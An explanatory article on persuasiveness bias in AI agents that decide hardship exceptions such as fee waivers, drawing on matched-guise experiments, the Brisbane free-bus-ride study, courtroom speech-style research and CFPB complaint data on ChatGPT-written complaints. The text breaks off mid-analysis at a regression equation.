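# Persuasiveness bias in who receives hardship exceptions from AI agents

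## What a hardship exception is and how persuasion can distort it

A hardship exception is a departure from a rule, such as a fee waiver, a late refund or an extension, granted because of the circumstances of the person asking (the claimant). Clerks, call-centre staff and their supervisors have long decided such requests. A company can now give this job to an AI agent, a program built on a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that reads a customer's message, answers it and can change the customer's account.

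Suppose two customers of one card company lose their jobs in the same week, miss the same payment and each incur a $30 late fee. The first types a single sentence to the company's agent: "I lost my job and paid late, so please waive the fee." The second writes four paragraphs about carrying her things to the car in a cardboard box, the evening when she could not bring herself to open the post, and how hard she finds it to ask for help. If the agent waives only the second customer's fee, and does so because of how she told her story, it shows persuasiveness bias, which means granting one claimant more than another with the same need and evidence because of how they present their case.

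Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes equity as "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". Legislators write for the usual case, so Aristotle says an unusual one should be decided as the legislator would have decided it had he known of it. A late fee fits this pattern fairly well, although a fee schedule is not a law. The fee is meant to make people pay on time, and it can do little to achieve that when someone had no money on the due date.

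Picking out the unusual cases still takes discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open. *Discretion Definition*, an entry in the legal publisher Nolo's dictionary, applies the term to private parties as well as to judges and officials, and notes that contracts often confer it. A company that tells its agent to waive one late fee a year "for genuine hardship" has conferred discretion, because it has left "genuine hardship" undefined. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) applies the legal idea to AI systems and argues that discretion is unavoidable wherever principles conflict or fail to settle a case. The paper warns that the people who hold such discretion may use it arbitrarily, and that models trained on their judgements develop their own ways of exercising it. Its data are ratings of how safe a model's answers are, not decisions about money or fees.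 But the fee waiver raises the same problem, because "treat customers alike" and "help customers in difficulty" conflict, and the company's instruction does not rank them.

The agent usually cannot check what the claimant tells it. A former employer or a benefits office has proof of a job loss, but a customer-service agent ordinarily has access to neither, only to the claimant's message and the company's own records. A bank's agent might notice that wages have stopped arriving, while a shoe retailer's agent would find only an order history. The agent could ask for a termination letter, but it has little means of telling a real letter from a forged one, and checking can easily cost more than waiving a $30 fee. So nearly all of the agent's evidence for the claim comes from the claimant's own message.

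### Content and delivery

Content is the facts a claim states, such as the loss, its cause and the evidence offered. Delivery is how the claimant expresses them, including vocabulary, grammar, politeness, confidence and emotional tone. Priest (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, an audit of language models that decide bank complaints, and specifies before testing which features should matter. The remedy should depend on content, which includes the evidence cited, the severity of the harm and any alleged error by the bank, and not on delivery, which includes grammar and politeness. Priest also has a middle category, structure, which covers features such as coherence and chronological order. Structure is treated as relevant only to procedure, so a muddled account may take longer to process but should not lead to a smaller remedy.

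Real messages often differ in both wording and facts. Suppose the second customer adds that her plant closed, that she had paid on time for six years and that she starts a new job on Monday. A careful human clerk would want to know these things. The closure suggests that the job loss was not her fault, and fault figures in many deservingness heuristics, the rules of thumb by which people judge who merits help. The new job suggests that one waiver will be enough. An agent that treats her better for these reasons is responding to content, so the definition of persuasiveness bias does not cover it. Yet the first customer may also have paid on time for six years and not known that it mattered, and knowing which facts to mention is part of being good at asking.

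Detail does seem to help. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is a US agency that forwards consumers' complaints to the companies concerned. In *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) found that more detailed complaints were more likely to get a prompt response. The result is consistent with two explanations: the extra detail may have given the companies something to act on, or it may have suggested that the customer would persist.

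The effect of politeness is also hard to isolate, even though politeness seems to be purely a matter of delivery. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) tested whether polite complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) were more likely to get a response within 15 days. They paired each complaint that got a response in time with a similarly worded one that didn't, scored all of them with a politeness classifier, and compared the most polite quarter with the least polite quarter, 4,000 complaints in all. In the raw comparison, the most polite complaints were 3.0 percentage points more likely to get a response in time (10% and 12% differ by two percentage points). Adjusting for the product and the company raised the estimate to 4.0 points, and also adjusting for the rest of the text, with improved politeness labels, raised it to 10.3.

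Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, returned to the same question with another method. They found a raw difference of −3.8 points, with polite complaints doing worse, but after adjustment the difference was +20.0 points. Such a reversal can occur when polite and rude writers complain about different things. If polite people happen to bring the slow, difficult disputes, politeness will look harmful until the analyst compares similar disputes. But the analyst cannot simply hold the whole text constant, because two complaints with identical wording are equally polite. Gui and Veitch instead train a language model to predict each complaint's outcome twice, first assuming it is polite and then assuming it is rude. They then adjust the comparison using only those two predictions in place of the full text.

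Neither adjusted figure is very reliable. In Gui and Veitch's simulations, where they knew the true effect, the method's 95% intervals contained it in only 57% to 87% of runs. A prompt reply is also not the same as a remedy. The disagreement is more informative than either figure because anyone who looks for persuasiveness bias in an agent's logs by comparing moving messages with plain ones will face the same difficulty. The people who write the two kinds of message may differ in what has happened to them.

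### The measure and the matched-guise test

The quantity to estimate is

P(grant | same need, compelling telling) − P(grant | same need, plain telling)

where P(grant | …) is the probability that the agent grants the exception under the conditions after the bar. If an agent waives the fee for 70% of compelling versions and 55% of plain versions of the same needs, the difference is 15 points. Zero means that the telling makes no difference on average.

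Comparing claims with the "same need" calls for an intervention that changes how a claimant describes her circumstances but leaves the circumstances alone. Pryzant and colleagues write effects of this kind as E[Y; do(T=1)] − E[Y; do(T=0)], where Y is the outcome, T is a property of the text such as politeness, E is an average, and "do" means that somebody sets T instead of merely observing it. Researchers must first decide whether the new description may also state different facts. If the stated facts stay fixed, the difference isolates the effect of delivery, which is persuasiveness bias in the strict sense. If only the underlying need stays fixed, the difference also includes whatever a claimant gains by knowing what to disclose. Follow-up questions from the agent could reduce that gain without changing the bias towards good delivery.

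A matched-guise test performs the intervention by presenting the same content in different styles or voices and comparing the responses. Lambert, Hodgson, Gardner and Fillenbaum devised it in Montreal to study attitudes to French and English. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. They recorded four bilingual men, each reading a passage of philosophical prose once in French and once in English, added two other voices, and played the ten recordings to listeners who believed they were hearing ten different men. The listeners were 130 Montrealers with an average age of 18.5, according to Kircher (2014), in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, and the sessions took place in 1958 and 1959. The listeners rated every voice on traits such as intelligence and dependability. Because the speaker and the passage stayed the same, the experimenters could attribute any difference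 between a man's two ratings to the language.

Both English- and French-speaking listeners rated the English guises more favourably. Preston's follow-up thesis at McGill University, *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (1963), adds that these ratings correlated only weakly with separate measures of the listeners' attitudes. Much of the method's appeal is that it can pick up judgements that direct questions miss.

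Using the same speaker for both languages controlled for less than it seems to. Preston pointed out that a speaker's voice may change with his language, so that he actually sounds less intelligent in one of them. The guises also differed in class. All the English ones were middle-class Montreal English, but one man spoke Parisian French and another a lower-class Canadian French of the backwoods. Soukup questions whether listeners must be unaware that they are hearing one person twice. When she tried out an experiment in Oman, a man recognised his own aunt and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi, a minority language, than when she spoke Arabic. Recognition is hardly a concern with language models, because an experimenter can start a new conversation for each version.

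The guises for hardship claims are usually written. The experimenter takes one claim, produces a moving version and a plain one, gives each to the agent and compares the decisions. The rewriting is the weak point, because it can change the facts along with the style. Priest instructed two language models to change the style of bank complaints and preserve every fact, then had two other models check a sample. One flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. A rewrite that turns "I think the bank charged me twice" into "the bank charged me twice" makes the claim more certain, and certainty about an event is arguably part of the content. An experimenter who doesn't check for such changes may report a response to facts as a response to style.

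The Montreal listeners also had no benefit to grant or refuse. They recorded impressions of personality, and a low mark for dependability had no consequences for the speaker. Finding out whether an unfavourable impression leads to a refused waiver requires tests with actual decisions.

### The group gap and individual instability

Preston's results also show differences between speakers that an average over all of them would mostly have hidden. English Canadian listeners generally rated the women more favourably in French and the men more favourably in English. Even when two speakers were of the same sex and spoke the same kind of French, switching languages moved their ratings in opposite directions about as often as in the same direction.

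Decisions about money can behave the same way, so a test needs to measure two things. The first is the group gap, which is the average difference in outcomes between two styles or groups. Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in this average. The second is individual instability, which is the share of cases where two versions of the same claim receive different decisions, regardless of which version gets the better outcome.

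In an invented test, an agent decides 100 claims, each in a polished and a plain version. In 91 pairs it gives both versions the same answer. In 5 it grants only the polished version, and in 4 only the plain one. The gap is (5 − 4)/100, or 1 point, and the instability is (5 + 4)/100, or 9%. An auditor who reported only the gap would make the agent look almost even-handed, although its decision on nine claims depended on which version it read. Nine differing pairs cannot split more evenly than five to four, so this test gives no real evidence that the agent favours polished claims. If the agent had granted only the polished version in all nine, the gap would have been 9 points and the instability still 9%.

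Some flips have nothing to do with style, because a language model can give different answers to identical text. The experimenter should therefore also submit the same version twice and count how often the decision changes. Priest reports gaps and instability separately for this reason, and found small gaps and larger instability in language models.

Bias and instability are different kinds of unfairness. Someone who writes plainly to a card company probably writes plainly to a landlord and an airline too, so if all their agents favor persuasive writing, even a small bias disadvantages the same person repeatedly. The harm from instability falls more randomly. A claimant can't detect either problem because she sends one message and gets one answer.

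### Whether a compelling story is evidence of real need

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the agent is right to give weight to a compelling story. A job loss is easier to describe for someone who has lived through one than for someone inventing it. If genuine claimants tell compelling stories more often than false claimants do, such a story is evidence that the claim is genuine, and an agent that cannot check anything else would be foolish to ignore it.

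The logic is sound but has limits, as an invented example shows. Half of 1,000 claims are genuine. Half of the genuine claimants are fluent, and 80% of them tell a compelling story. The other half are plain-spoken, and 30% of them tell one. Among false claimants, 40% tell a compelling story.

| Claimants | Claims | Compelling stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine and fluent | 250 | 200 | 80% |
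| Genuine and plain-spoken | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| False | 500 | 200 | 40% |

Of the 475 claims with compelling stories, 275 are genuine, so a compelling story raises the probability that a claim is genuine from 50% to about 58% (275/475). Without one, the probability falls to about 43% (225/525). An agent that grants only the claims with compelling stories decides 575 of the 1,000 claims correctly, compared with 500 if it granted or refused them all.

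The agent grants waivers to 40% of false claimants but only 30% of genuine, plain-spoken ones. It gains 7.5 points of accuracy, but with a 50-point gap in approval rates between persuasive and plain-spoken genuine claimants, whose need is the same.

A shift from 50% to 58% also probably shouldn't change the decision often. Suppose the company thinks refusing a genuine claim is twice as bad as granting a false one. It should then grant the waiver whenever the probability that the claim is genuine exceeds one third. Both 43% and 58% do, so everyone should get the waiver regardless of the story. If the company thinks a false grant is twice as bad, the threshold is two thirds and nobody should get the waiver. On these figures, the story matters only when the company considers a wrongful refusal between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful grant.

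The defence is stronger if lying well is difficult. If only 10% of false claimants could tell a compelling story, such a story would raise the probability that a claim is true to about 85%, and the agent would lose useful evidence by ignoring it. However, the agent would still refuse 70% of the genuine plain-spoken claimants. If the story is informative because of particulars, such as the date the plant closed or the employer's name, those are part of its content, and the agent can ask the plain-spoken claimant for them too. The defence supports favouring better delivery only where the wording itself separates true claims from false ones after the agent has considered the facts.

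The 40% isn't fixed either, because claimants can learn what works. Once false claimants tell compelling stories 55% of the time, the average for genuine claimants in the example, the story carries no information about need. An agent that kept granting exceptions based on the story would still turn away 70% of the genuine plain-spoken claimants, and would be right only half the time.

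## Discretion exercised by people: free bus rides and courtroom testimony

In ordinary records, a claimant's background is hard to tell apart from her way of speaking, because fluent callers are often well educated or members of the majority group. Two experiments on people separate them. On buses in Australia, testers of different ethnicities asked for a free ride in the same words, so differences in the outcome mainly reflect who was asking. In a simulated American trial, actors gave the same testimony in two speaking styles, so differences in the jurors' reactions reflect delivery. Neither experiment covers people who never ask. The best evidence about them comes from research on families and schools.

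### Free rides in Brisbane

*The Colour of a Free Ride* (Mujcic and Frijters, 2021) reports 1,552 encounters between bus drivers and testers who could not pay. The tester boarded and scanned a travel card with a zero balance, which made the card reader flash red and sound an alert. The tester then told the driver, "I do not have any money, but I need to get to", and named a station about two kilometres away. A ticket cost A$4.50. The tester noted whether the driver allowed the ride, the driver's apparent age and ethnicity, the weather and how full the bus was.

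An earlier version of the paper, Mujcic and Frijters's *Still Not Allowed on the Bus* (2013), describes the design in more detail. The 29 testers, aged 19 to 32, worked between May 2011 and June 2012. They were told to use a normal voice, keep an even manner and never argue, and research assistants watched some encounters undercover to check that they complied. Nobody told the testers that the study was about race, because testers who know what result a researcher expects may help to produce it. They wore casual clothes in most encounters, and in some they wore either a business suit with a briefcase or a replica army uniform. The table gives the share of encounters in which the driver granted a free ride, with the number of encounters in brackets.

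| Tester | Casual clothes | Suit and briefcase | Army uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% (276) | 93% (60) | 97% (30) |
| Asian (mainly Chinese) | 73% (429) | 69% (35) | 90% (21) |
| Indian | 51% (320) | 83% (35) | 93% (30) |
| Black | 36% (256) | 67% (30) | 77% (30) |

In casual clothes, white testers got a free ride twice as often as black testers.

The request is close to a pure hardship exception. The script kept the stated need the same, the driver could not check whether the tester really had no money, and the driver lost nothing by carrying one more passenger. It differs from the late-fee case in two ways. The testers gave no reason for being out of money, so the drivers had even less information than a card company's agent. The drivers also lacked permission. According to the 2013 paper, their employment agreement forbade free rides for adults, while Warwick Business School's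 press release *White passengers more likely to get a free ride, research shows* describes the rules as mostly discouraging them. An AI agent with authority to waive fees breaks no rule by doing so. A driver who is taking a small risk may be choosier about whom to take it for, and drivers were less generous when more passengers could see them, granting 56% of requests when the bus was about half full or more and 67% when it was emptier. After adjusting for other differences, a fuller bus improved white testers' chances by about 10 points and worsened everyone else's.

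Only five of the testers were black and six were white, so a few unusually likeable or unlikeable people could have distorted the comparison. Mujcic and Frijters allowed for this in a regression that also adjusted for the weather, the crowd and how attractive, aggressive and trustworthy each tester looked to 40 raters. They estimated a gap of 44 points between black and white testers, with a standard error of 7.7, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 29 to 59 points. Even 29 points is a large difference when the testers used identical words. But the raters judged photographs, so the adjustment does not cover voices. The testers' accents, which are part of delivery, were not controlled, so some of the apparent response to skin colour may have been a response to speech.

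Drivers gave free rides to 81% of testers in suits and 60% of those in casual clothes, which is odd if they were trying to help the neediest, since a suit and briefcase suggest that the wearer has money. Black testers in suits got free rides nearly as often as white testers in T-shirts. The raw figures probably exaggerate the effect of suits, because only selected testers wore them. When the regression allowed for differences between individual testers, a suit made almost no difference for white testers. It helped black testers by about 21 percentage points more than white testers, but this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Drivers did respond to need, granting 87% of requests in the rain and 62% in sunshine, when walking was easier.

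In 2013 Mujcic and Frijters argued that the racial gap arose because drivers favoured people who seemed to belong to their own group, and that a uniform or a suit signalled membership. Mujcic later wrote, in Warwick Business School's *The hidden cost of discrimination*, that drivers showed no sign of favouring their own ethnic group and more likely used race to guess whether a customer was telling the truth. Both accounts rest on the same 1,552 encounters. Black drivers accepted black testers in 68% of 37 encounters and white testers in 83% of 18, too few to decide between the explanations. If the second is right, drivers treated identity as evidence of honesty, much as an agent might treat a compelling story as evidence of need, and refused honest black passengers because of what they believed about other people.

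Drivers described their behaviour quite differently when asked about it. A few months after the experiment, research assistants showed each of 108 drivers a photograph of one tester in casual clothes and asked whether they would let that person ride. Of the drivers shown a black tester, 86% said yes, but in the experiment drivers had let on only 36% of casually dressed black testers. Of those shown a white tester, 67% said yes, and drivers had let on 72%. Half of the drivers who said yes called it very important that "this kind of person deserves some help", and only 11% said the same about being able to relate to the person. About 91% of those who said no called their work agreement very important. The sample is small because the bus company told its drivers to stop taking part. Mujcic and Frijters regard the answers as dishonest, although some drivers may sincerely have expected to behave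 better than they do with a few seconds to decide. Similarly, a company should not put much trust in its AI agent's answer when it asks whether the agent treats customers alike.

### Powerful and powerless testimony

The bus testers all spoke one scripted sentence, so the experiment cannot show how much a better or worse delivery would have changed their chances. A group at Duke University had studied delivery in court in the 1970s. Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978), in *The Power of Language*, describe how the group recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina, and picked out a set of habits that tended to occur together:

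- hedges, such as "I think", "kinda" and "sort of";
- hesitation forms, such as "uh", "um" and "well";
- polite forms, such as "sir" and "please";
- question intonation, a rising pitch at the end of a statement;
- intensifiers, such as "very" and "definitely", used so often that the speaker hardly seems serious without them.

The group called this style "powerless" because poor and uneducated witnesses used it most. Women used it more than men. The "powerful" style has few of these features and was more common among expert witnesses and well-educated men in white-collar jobs. When a lawyer asks a witness how long she waited for an ambulance, she replies in the powerful style, "Twenty minutes." In the powerless style, she begins, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes."

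For the experiment, actors recorded testimony from a real trial in both styles, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The woman's powerless tape contained 22 hedges, 73 hesitation forms and 35 intensifiers. Her powerful tape contained 2, 13 and none. The listeners were 96 undergraduates, who took the part of jurors in a lawsuit over a patient's death after a car and an ambulance collided. The witness was a friend of the patient who had been in the ambulance. Each student heard only one tape and then rated the witness from −5 to +5, so this was a matched-guise test in which nobody could recognise a voice from an earlier version. These are the average ratings:

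| Rating of the witness | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

All ten comparisons favour the powerful style, and nine are significant at the 5% level. The tenth, on how convincing the woman was, falls just short of that level.

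It is less clear that the jurors were wrong to react as they did. Changing the style of the testimony also changed how certain the witness claimed to be, as can happen when bank complaints are rewritten, and a juror may reasonably rely less on "it seems like it was about twenty minutes" than on "twenty minutes". Certainty cannot fully explain the results, because "uh" and "sir" have no bearing on what the witness saw. But the tapes varied all the features together, so the ratings don't show how much each contributed. Hedging would usually be less informative in a hardship claim than it was in this trial. People may misjudge a twenty-minute wait, but they know whether they have lost their job, and "I guess I sort of lost my job" probably reflects embarrassment or habit.

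A witness is also not asking for help. Hesitation might make someone seem less competent but also more distressed or more in need, and a clerk deciding on a waiver could respond to either impression. The Duke ratings therefore give good reason to expect that delivery affects whether people believe a claim, but they are much weaker evidence that plain or hesitant claimants get fewer exceptions. Conley and colleagues changed the original manslaughter case to a civil one partly so they could ask about the amount of damages, but the results they report are ratings of the witness.

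Witnesses could also do worse by trying too hard to sound formal. The Duke group noticed an ambulance attendant who said "seventy-two hours" for three days and was "not cognizant" of things he had forgotten. When an actor gave testimony in this strained, overformal style, listeners rated how convincing he was at 2.05, against 3.19 for the same evidence in ordinary formal speech. His competence rating fell from 2.19 to −0.09. People who write to a bank or a government office often use official-sounding language in the same way, so the penalty may fall on claimants who are trying to be taken seriously.

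### Repeating the courtroom result

The Duke group repeated its experiment to see whether a warning would help. One third of the new jurors heard only a standard instruction from the judge. Another third also heard that speaking styles differ with background and that they should decide whether the differences affected whether they believed a witness. For the rest, the judge added examples of powerless speech and explained that some people habitually talk this way. The male witness was more convincing when he used the powerful style, by 2.2 points under the standard instruction, 1.9 under the general warning and 2.6 under the detailed one. Neither warning significantly reduced the effect of style. However, even the detailed warning left open the possibility that a hesitant witness "really does not know what actually happened", and it included no instruction to disregard style, so a firmer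 warning might have done more.

Other studies have found similar effects. In a simulated trial, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) found that speakers who used few hedges and hesitations seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Hedges and hesitations also affected listeners' judgments of guilt, which are closer to decisions than ratings of competence are. Johnson and Vinson (1990), in *Placement and Frequency*, used a budget hearing, where speakers want money, and found that a speaker who began with hedges and hesitations could not repair the bad impression by switching to powerful speech later. If a service agent reacts the same way, a claimant's opening message could matter more than her answers to follow-up questions.

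The effects of identity and delivery were not entirely separate in this research. In *Language Style and Sex Bias in the Courtroom*, Wright and Hosman (1983) found that a witness's sex was related to how listeners rated the credibility and attractiveness of witnesses who used hedges or intensifiers.

Early studies did not establish that powerless speech makes people less likely to agree with a speaker, rather than just think less of her. It was also unclear whether the effect would occur in writing, which is how most claimants reach an AI agent. Sparks, Areni and Cox reported in 1998 that style changed persuasion when people heard or watched a message but not when they read a transcript. Areni and Sparks, in *Language power and persuasion*, later found that style influenced attitudes towards an invented electronics product in print as well as on video. The evidence for written claims is therefore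 mixed, and a product pitch is quite different from a plea for a refund.

*"Powerful/Powerless" language in court* (2002) challenges both the method of the Duke research and its claims about powerless speech. The original experiment has some obvious weaknesses. It used a single passage of testimony, and its listeners were students who gave individual ratings without discussing the testimony as jurors would. A real jury would also hear other witnesses and see documents, so impressions of one speaker might count for less than in a hardship claim, where the claimant is often the only witness.

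### Why front-line staff go by impressions

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known explanation of how public employees use discretion in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. They have more clients than they can properly attend to, their goals are vague or conflict, and supervisors see few of their decisions. They cope by sorting people into types and following routines. Because they cannot do their best for everyone, they make an extra effort for clients who seem deserving, cooperative or likely to benefit. Lipsky attributed much of this to their working conditions and thought that even well-meaning people would do it.

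This account fits a bus driver with a queue at the door and a timetable to keep more obviously than it fits an AI agent. An agent can easily ask every claimant several follow-up questions, and it does not get tired. It can also log its decisions, whereas a free bus ride leaves no record, which, as Warwick Business School observes, makes it hard for people who miss out to complain. But like the driver, the agent cannot check the story, and a model trained on human writing and human ratings may have picked up people's shortcuts without ever having been short of time. Giving an agent time and information is therefore sensible, but Lipsky's argument does not show that this will stop it from going by impressions.

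### Exceptions go to people who ask

The experiment on the Brisbane buses required every tester to ask for a ride, but outside experiments, many people with a good claim do not make it. In *Unequal Childhoods* (2003), the sociologist Annette Lareau described how middle-class American parents question teachers and doctors and teach their children to expect adults to adjust to them. Working-class and poor parents more often deferred to professionals or kept their distance. For *Negotiating Opportunities* (2018), the sociologist Jessica Calarco followed children through an American elementary school. The middle-class children asked for help, extra time and exemptions more often. They kept asking when a teacher hesitated, and teachers often gave in. Working-class children usually tried to manage by themselves, partly because their parents had taught them not to bother the teacher.

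These are close observations of small numbers of families, and a child who wants help with a worksheet is not a customer with a late fee. They do suggest why a fair agent could still produce unequal results. The chance that someone in need receives an exception is

P(receive | need) = P(ask | need) × P(grant | ask, need)

Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with the same need. In the first group 60 people ask for an exception, in the second 30 do, and the agent grants 70% of the requests from each group. Then 42 people in the first group get the exception and 21 in the second. A matched-guise test of this agent would correctly show no persuasiveness bias, because the inequality comes entirely from how many people asked. The agent cannot correct it by judging messages more fairly, but the company could by granting relief without waiting for a request.

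Differences in how readily people ask for exceptions also make an agent's records harder to interpret. If people in the second group write only when they are desperate, their claims will be stronger on average, and an even-handed agent should approve a larger share of them. Equal approval rates could then hide a bias against that group.

Persistence matters too when the agent's decisions are unstable. Suppose an agent approves a borderline claim half the time, and each attempt is independent of the last. A claimant who accepts the first answer has a 50% chance of getting the waiver. One who starts a new conversation after a refusal has a 75% chance, and a third attempt raises that to 87.5%. Instability that looks random across messages would then favour people who have learned to try again after a refusal.

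## Complaints to US banks written with and without ChatGPT

When a customer complains about an American bank or lender, she states her case in writing, the firm decides whether to give her anything, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the outcome. These complaints therefore provide a record of real decisions, whereas the Brisbane bus drivers left no record of whom they let on and the mock jurors at Duke had nothing to give. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some customers have also had a program write or edit their complaints, which lets researchers study how better wording affects the outcome.

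### How a complaint reaches a firm

A customer usually fills in a form on the CFPB's website, naming the product and the company and describing what happened. The CFPB forwards the complaint to the company through a secure site. According to the CFPB's *Company Portal Manual* (2015), the employee who handled a complaint could see the customer's account of events, any documents she attached, the outcome she wanted, her name and her billing address. The company decides what to do and has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it needs longer. The CFPB does not judge who is right. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Private Education Loan Ombudsman Receives Record Number of Complaints*, it confirms that the customer has a relationship with the company but does not check her allegations.

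Companies close most complaints in one of three ways. Monetary relief is a benefit that the company can state in dollars, such as a refunded fee. Non-monetary relief is another action that the CFPB could verify, such as correcting a credit report, stopping a debt collector's calls or changing the terms of an account. If a company closes a complaint "with explanation", the customer gets only a written answer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025. Companies gave monetary relief in fewer than 1% of those they received, non-monetary relief in 37% and an explanation in 53%. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of all complaints. Companies gave monetary relief in 0.02% of credit reporting complaints and 12% of credit card complaints.

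Most of these customers allege an error and do not plead hardship. In debt collection, 45% of complaints concern a debt that the customer says she does not owe, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Releases Annual Report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA)*. *Consumers’ Basic Bank Account Complaints and Their Financial Hardships* (Birkenmaier and Stratman, 2025) sorts complaints about bank accounts into problems such as fraud, withheld funds and faulty cash machines. It treats hardship as a result of the bank's problem, whereas in a hardship claim it is the reason for bending a rule. Bank staff can look up whether the bank charged a fee twice, so they should depend less on the customer's wording than an agent who hears about a lost job, which suggests wording could matter more in hardship claims. But clear wording also helps staff find an error in the records, and hardship claims lose that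 benefit when the records hold nothing to find. The people who decided these complaints were complaint handlers at the firms or volunteers playing that role, and language models may react differently.

### The gap between rich and poor areas

*The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (Haendler and Heimer, 2021) measured the outcomes of complaints filed between January 2014 and March 2020, before ChatGPT was available. It used customers' zip codes to estimate the income and racial make-up of their areas. About 5% of complaints ended in monetary relief. The share was 4.21% in the poorest fifth of areas and 6.26% in the richest fifth, so complaints from the poorest areas were about a third less likely to bring money. The gap by race was similar, with relief for 3.95% of complaints from the areas with the largest shares of Black residents and 5.92% from those with the smallest. Rich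 and poor areas filed about the same number of complaints, so reluctance to complain does not explain the gap in outcomes. If people in poor areas had more problems to complain about, though, reluctance may still have kept some of them from complaining.

Much of the income gap reflects what people complained about and which company they complained to. Without adjusting for either, complaints from an area one standard deviation richer than another were about 0.6 percentage points more likely to receive monetary relief. When Haendler and Heimer compared complaints about the same product or the same company, the difference fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 points but remained statistically significant.

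Haendler and Heimer also asked whether customers in poorer areas wrote worse complaints. The CFPB had published the text of only 39% of complaints, so they compared those, counting the words and applying two readability formulas. One was the Flesch reading ease score, in which a higher number means easier text:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

They found little difference in length or complexity between complaints from rich and poor areas, and concluded that the quality of the complaints did not explain the gap. But readability is a poor measure of how convincing a complaint is. "I lost my job and paid late, so please waive the fee" has 12 words and 12 syllables, which gives it a readability score of 110. Changing "job" to "cat" weakens the case for a waiver but doesn't change the score. Two groups could therefore have equal scores even if handlers found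 one group's complaints much more persuasive.

Haendler and Heimer preferred a political explanation. Under President Obama, monetary relief went to 5.47% of complaints from the poorest areas and 6.9% of those from the richest. Under President Trump, the figures were 3.48% and 5.78%. Relief fell soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, months before his choice of director took over the CFPB, so they inferred that firms expected a weaker regulator. They suggested that firms then made fewer concessions to customers who brought in the least revenue, but they had no direct evidence of this. When they controlled for differences between companies, the widening of the income gap was no longer statistically significant.

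Their follow-up, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), uses confidential CFPB data on nearly two million complaints and puts more emphasis on customers' behavior. Customers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach supporting documents, and they got better responses from firms. A successful complaint brought an average of $1,470. When the CFPB reviewed companies' responses and pointed out deficiencies, customers received more money, but better-off customers gained disproportionately.

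Knowing what to ask for and what to enclose affects a complaint's content, so this pattern is not strictly persuasiveness bias. A chatbot could narrow the difference by telling an inexperienced customer to request a refund and attach her statement.

### Detecting AI-written complaints

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, studied 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They ran each complaint through a commercial detector that estimates the probability that AI wrote the text. An earlier version of the paper, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2025), identifies the detector as Winston AI and reports that a second one, Originality.AI, agreed with it 94.1% of the time. They classed a complaint as AI-written if its score was at least 99% and as human-written if its score was 5% or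 less.

The detector flagged almost none of the complaints written before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that it raises few false alarms. After ChatGPT's release, the share of AI-written complaints rose steeply, reaching 9.8% by March 2024. The older complaints cannot be used to estimate how many AI-written ones the detector misses. A customer who used ChatGPT to tidy a few sentences could easily be counted as human-written, which would probably make ChatGPT look less useful than it is.

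Firms gave some kind of relief for 49.3% of AI-written complaints and 39.9% of human-written ones. Since firms seldom pay money, most of this relief must have been non-monetary, such as a corrected credit report. The result may therefore not apply to fee waivers, which cost the firm money each time.

The raw difference is also a poor estimate of ChatGPT's effect, because customers chose whether to use it. They may have used it more for problems that firms readily fix, which would exaggerate its effect. They may also have used it because they struggled with official letters and expected to do badly, which would hide some of its effect. The results suggest that both happened. In the raw comparison, the odds of relief (the chance of relief divided by the chance of no relief) were about 46% higher for AI-written complaints. Adjusting for the month and for around 200 types of issue reduced this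 to 22%. In a fuller model that also tried to account for unrecorded differences between customers, the figure was 40%. The models differ in several ways, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Shin and colleagues call the second problem negative selection. Among customers who looked alike in the data, those more likely to use AI were less likely to get relief without it.

### Separating the tool from its users

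Randomly choosing which customers could use ChatGPT would solve the problem. Shin and colleagues had no such experiment, so they looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that made people more likely to use ChatGPT but did not otherwise affect the firm's decision. They used two, both measured by zip code in census surveys from 2017 to 2021: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. People need the internet to use ChatGPT, and people who are less comfortable writing English have more reason to use it.

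The calculation has two steps. The first predicts how likely each complaint is to be AI-written, using the two instruments along with the date, the type of complaint and facts about the area such as income and education. The difference between this prediction and what the customer actually did is the residual, and it reflects her personal reasons for using or avoiding the tool. The second step predicts the outcome:

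log-odds of relief = 0.339 × (AI-written) − 0.031 × (residual) + other factors

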